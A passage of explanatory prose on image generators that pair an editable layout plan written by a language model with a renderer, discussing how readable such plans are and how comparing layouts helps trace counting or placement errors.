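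Such systems are useful because a person can predict from the layout what the picture will contain and where, which is what readability requires. The renderer can still represent hair and shadows in whatever way worked best in training. But its latents are as opaque as before, and the language model that writes the plan is opaque too, so a user who sees that the cube is on the left still can't see why the model put it there.

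How much an editable plan helps depends on the picture. For a poster, the plan can contain nearly everything the designer cares about, but a portrait's plan may contain only "smiling woman, grey coat". The renderer or a reference picture then supplies everything that makes her a particular person.

The split also makes errors easier to trace. If a picture has six cups instead of seven, Ye and colleagues' system can check the code. The agent made the mistake if the code also has six cups, and the generator did if the code has seven. With Reve's service for deriving layouts from pictures, a program could make a similar check by comparing the layout it sent to the renderer with one derived from the resulting picture. This should reveal that the renderer had swapped the cube and the ball, but it would not reveal a missing scuff unless one of the layouts had a region for it.
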